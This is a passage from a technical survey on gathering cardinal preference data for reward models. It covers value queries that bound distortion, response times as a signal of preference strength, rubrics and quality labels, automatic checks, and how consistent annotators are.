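A method that already has everyone's rankings may need only a few numbers. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies a group choosing one of $m$ options. The method can query any person's value for any option, and it tries to maximise the group's total value. The paper proves that if the number of queries per person grows with the square of $\log m$, distortion stays below a constant however many options there are.

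The method works like this:

1. Ask each person for the value of her favourite option.
2. Find the last option in her ranking that is worth at least about half as much. Start in the middle of the ranking, then ask about the middle of whichever half must contain the boundary, and so on.
3. Repeat this for about a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to roughly $1/m$ of the favourite's value.
4. Treat all options between two boundaries as having the value at the lower boundary, and options below the last boundary as worth nothing. Choose the option with the highest total.

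With 1,024 options, finding one boundary takes ten questions, because each answer halves the remaining part of the ranking. About ten boundaries cover the range from the favourite to a thousandth of its value. The method therefore needs about 100 answers per person instead of 1,024, and it estimates every value above the last boundary to within a factor of about two.

Ignoring the lowest values loses little. Each is at most about $1/m$ of the value the same person gives their favourite option. The favourites are spread over at most $m$ options, so the winning option's total value is at least $1/m$ of the combined value of everyone's favourites. The ignored part of any option's value is therefore at most about as large as the winner's total.

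Using fewer boundaries saves questions but weakens the guarantee. With $k$ boundaries, the distortion is at most $2m^{1/(k+1)}$. For 1,024 options this gives:

| Boundaries | Questions per person | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 64 |
| 4 | 41 | 8 |
| 10 | 101 | 3.8 |

Asking each person for the values of her top 101 options would guarantee only 11.1. With only 16 options, the method could need up to 17 questions, so one might as well ask for every value.

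The guarantee still holds, with a worse constant, if each answer is within a constant factor of the truth. But the method adds up different people's values, so someone who reports everything in larger numbers has more influence. The method also requires values with a meaningful zero, as does distortion.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that a number of questions proportional to $\log m$ would be enough. Some problems need even fewer. One is pairing people from two groups so that no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) gives a method for this that achieves a distortion of 2 with one value question per person. In *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, Pulyassary and Swamy (2025) study choosing a committee of two or more when each person's cost depends on her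 distance from the members. Rankings alone can't bound the distortion in that problem, but a few value questions reduce it to a constant.

*Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) argues that answering even a logarithmic number of questions may be too demanding, so it studies what a method can achieve with two questions per person.

Zhao and colleagues suggest applying Amanatidis and colleagues' result to language models, treating prompts as voters and the model's strategies as the options. The number of values needed grows slowly with the number of strategies, but the original method would need those values for every prompt, along with a full ranking of the strategies. Most preference datasets contain far less. An engineer could collect the values for a sample of prompts, or ask labellers to flag especially poor replies, as Zhao and colleagues propose. They leave open how to calibrate such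 answers to reflect true utility.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference, so the time they take can reveal how large a gap is. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence for both options until one is far enough ahead. With the amount of evidence she needs set to 1, a reward gap of $r$ gives

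$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh r}{r}.$$

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit. The times add information where the choices are nearly unanimous:

| Reward gap | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

An engineer would need thousands of choices to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5, but the average time to choose is two fifths shorter for the gap of 5. Choice times can also distinguish the parcel scales. A person takes longer to choose between A and B than between B and C if her scale is (3, 2, 0), and less time if it is (5, 2, 0).

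If each choice $Y$ counts as 1 or −1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average time. Most datasets have only one answer per pair, so the engineer needs a model to predict the average time $t$ for each pair, and errors in $t$ would distort the rewards. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem with the loss

$$\big( Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t \big)^2,$$

where $T$ is the observed time, $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of the gap from choices alone, and $r$ is the final estimate. Small errors in $t$ and $\tilde r$ then affect $r$ only through their squares and products, so halving them cuts the resulting error in $r$ to about a quarter.

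They prove that when rewards are linear in known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the times are included. By their formulas, estimating a gap of 3 takes about 34 times as many comparisons from choices alone as from choices and times together, while a gap of 1 takes less than twice as many. Their method also beat choice-only training in synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one on images.

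These gains assume that the psychological model holds and that everybody needs the same amount of evidence. But some people are quicker than others, and long replies take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups such as one annotator's answers. It trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the comparisons that the annotator made faster. Under reasonable assumptions, a complete enough order of the gaps determines the utilities up to a positive affine transformation.

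In simulations where annotators responded at different speeds, this method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match Bradley-Terry. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the information in those times. But a program generated all of them. The paper's language experiments instead used agreement between annotators to measure strength of preference, so none of its results shows how well real response times work for chatbot replies.

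Response times may also help when people disagree. In the population that Gölz and colleagues constructed, every comparison is a tie because a minority with strong preferences balances a majority with weak ones. The minority should answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under a model of this kind, a method that uses response times can recover the population's average preference without knowing who gave which answer. The paper adds that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, although recording them would take little work.

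### Rubrics, quality labels and automatic checks

People or programs can also score one reply at a time. A rubric lists criteria and assigns points to each, so its total is a number an agent can maximise. But whoever writes the rubric chooses the points, and adding them up assumes that one criterion's value doesn't depend on the others. That assumption fails for a medical answer that recommends a fatal dose, which shouldn't get half marks for a correct diagnosis.

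*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a few quality labels to give scores an absolute meaning. For each reply, its model assigns a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that one reply beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. When people have labelled a reply good, normal or bad, training moves the probability into the matching part of the scale. An engineer can then set a minimum acceptable score, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow because they include an arbitrary constant that can differ for each prompt.

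The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. But they did not measure the distances between ratings. The loss for comparisons depends only on which rating is higher, so the engineer still has to decide how much better "good" is than "normal".

Automatic checks avoid human scoring. Zhao and colleagues point out that the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use came from reinforcement learning with these checks, in areas such as coding, formal proofs and exams with definite answers. A check that only passes or fails a reply has two reward levels, so nobody has to decide where a middle level falls between them. But if every pass counts as 1, a program that controls a medical device earns the same reward as one that sorts a list of names, so the engineer still needs weights to trade one task against another. Creative writing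 and trip planning also lack a simple test of success.

### Do people score consistently enough?

The usual objection to numerical feedback is that people score inconsistently and use different scales. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) describes asking for numerical values as error-prone and mentally demanding. The language models Yu tested were less accurate when scoring single descriptions than when comparing two. In Whitfill and Slocum's study, labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

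How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Random errors average out with enough data, which may be why payments improved the choice between two models even though the labellers often disagreed. The engineer can handle differences in scale by standardising each person's numbers or using only their order. Afsharrad and colleagues found that even moving every label by one grade hardly changed their benchmark results.

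Errors that lean in one direction are harder to correct, because collecting more answers from the same people does not remove them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found such errors in two datasets of human feedback. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

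Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no real opinion on the question or make one up on the spot. This affects comparisons as well as ratings, since a person without an opinion can pick one of two replies as easily as a number. Before relying on either kind of answer, an engineer can check for this problem by asking some questions twice, in a different order or with different wording.

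| Method | Extra cost | What it fixes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Labellers estimate 6% to 10% more time | Makes gaps comparable across prompts | Every dollar is worth the same, and stated payments are proportional to real ones |
| Graded comparisons | A choice of several grades instead of two answers | Separates large gaps from small ones, even with one answer per pair | People use the grades consistently, and the noise follows a known curve |
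| A few values added to rankings | Full rankings, and values that grow in number with the square of the logarithm of the number of options | Limits the worst-case loss to a constant factor | Values share a unit and a zero, and answers are roughly right |
| Response times | Recording the time of each answer | Measures gaps when choices are nearly unanimous | Speed reflects strength of preference after allowing for reading time and personal pace |
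| Rubrics and quality labels | Writing criteria and labelling single replies | Gives scores an absolute standard | The points reflect importance and add up |
| Automatic checks | Building a reliable test | Replaces human scoring | A program can recognise success, and the tasks have suitable weights |
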